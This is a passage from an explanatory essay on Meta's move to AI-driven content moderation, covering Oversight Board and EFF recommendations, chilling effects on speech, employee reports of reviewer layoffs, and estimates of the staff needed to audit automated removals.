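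The Oversight Board's co-chairs raised the same concern in March 2026. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues told Meta to make sure that its safeguards can keep up with fast-breaking global crises. Meta says its new systems respond faster to real-world events and adapt to rapidly changing slang. Software can also keep working when a crisis prevents human reviewers from doing so, as the pandemic did in 2020. But a system may react within minutes and still react wrongly. Tests on posts from past crises, judged by people who know the region, would show how often that happens.

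### Posts that nobody writes

Some people will respond to unpredictable removals by saying less. A photographer who earns her living through an Instagram account might want to share a racist leaflet to condemn it but decide not to, even if she thinks the chance of losing the account is one in a thousand. She has more reason to keep quiet if she believes no person would look at her case.

Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Keydar and colleagues explain that some scholars consider it useful, because vague standards deter people who would otherwise say as much as a clear rule allowed. A platform might welcome that effect on abusive users. But people who condemn hate often use the same words as people who spread it, so both have reason to fear that the software will remove their posts.

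It is hard to measure how much speech is lost this way, because removal statistics can't include posts that nobody wrote. The Twitter and Nextdoor trials found no sign that prompts or filters made people write less, but neither tested people who expected their posts to be removed and had nobody to appeal to. In a 2025 joint declaration that EFF quotes, free-expression experts from the United Nations and three regional bodies warned that AI moderation risks "homogenisation of expression".

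Software could also reduce the uncertainty. A platform can let people check whether a draft would pass, which it couldn't afford to do with human reviewers. The photographer could then post with more confidence, but someone else could use the same tool to find an insult that the filter misses.

### Who would notice?

Finding and fixing these problems takes people who know the rules, the languages and how the software usually fails. In November 2026, the Guardian published an account by unnamed Meta employees of what had happened to such people at their company.

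The employees described "skeleton teams". *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* reports that layoffs had cut some groups by half or two-thirds, but in Dupré's milder version of the same passage, some teams still had half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee tried to contact particular teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Staff complained of wrongful removals and missed nuance outside English, and said mistakes had become harder to correct, even for users who know someone at Meta. Some suggested that opaque systems can obscure contentious decisions. Monitoring groups reported a surge in account restrictions around political events in Brazil, the EU, Turkey and the United States.

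Meta rejected the criticism. It said that the same rules apply to everyone on its platforms, that claims that it enforces them based on political affiliation are baseless, and that users can appeal. It also cited its tests, discussed earlier, in which the newer systems did better than humans on average.

The employees are unnamed, but they are direct witnesses to whether teams have disappeared, and the statement that Dupré quotes doesn't mention the cuts. Their testimony deserves less weight on whether the systems judge hate speech worse than reviewers did, which neither their complaints nor Meta's published averages can settle.

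Meta says that it tracks each model's accuracy after launch, watches for unexpected changes, and intends to strengthen its specialised team of policy experts. A small team could do part of this monitoring. Reading 400 removals a month in each of 100 languages, at 100 posts an hour, would take 400 hours a month, or between two and three full-time workers. If 90% of removals in a language were correct, a sample of that size would estimate the share to within about three percentage points.

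The hours understate the staff needed, though, because no three people can read 100 languages. A platform needs someone who understands each language and its politics, even if only for four hours a month. Looking for missed hate speech takes far longer. At the rate in the Twitter study, if the system catches half of the hateful posts, a reader would have to read about 69,000 of the remaining posts to find 100 that it missed. Doing that every month in 100 languages would occupy about 430 people. Better sampling would reduce that number, but a company that has dismissed most of its reviewers may have little idea of what it misses, even if it can still check what it removes.

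### Conditions for relying on AI

None of the main organisations in this debate asks platforms to stop using AI. In March, Aswad and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations, enforcement on a scale that people can't match, and improved moderation in languages that companies have neglected. They also worried about LLMs "effectively deciding what speech should stay" without human rights at the core of those decisions. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and to audit the models regularly on real decisions. They said moderation needs independent oversight whether it is done by people or machines.

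In 2020, EFF argued that the automation that platforms introduced during the pandemic should be temporary. It now accepts that automation will stay and makes eight recommendations, including that companies disclose when they use it, check their systems for bias in conflict zones and less-resourced languages, and hold outside suppliers to the same standards. It also wants lawmakers to avoid requiring automated moderation or dictating designs that favour particular opinions. EFF says that automation should help human moderators rather than replace them, and that people should decide appeals promptly. These two conditions would rule out moderation without human review.

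Meta says people remain in charge of its policies and the hardest decisions, so it disagrees with EFF mainly about ordinary posts. A wrongly deleted comment matters little to a company that handles billions of comments, but EFF would still give the person who wrote it the right to a human decision.

The Oversight Board's statements are less specific about when a person must decide. In October, the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research that will lead to guidance for the whole industry. The Board asked the public how LLMs compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a case to a person, and how appeals should work. The Board will also draw on confidential early access to Meta's new enforcement system, so outsiders may not be able to check all the evidence behind its advice.
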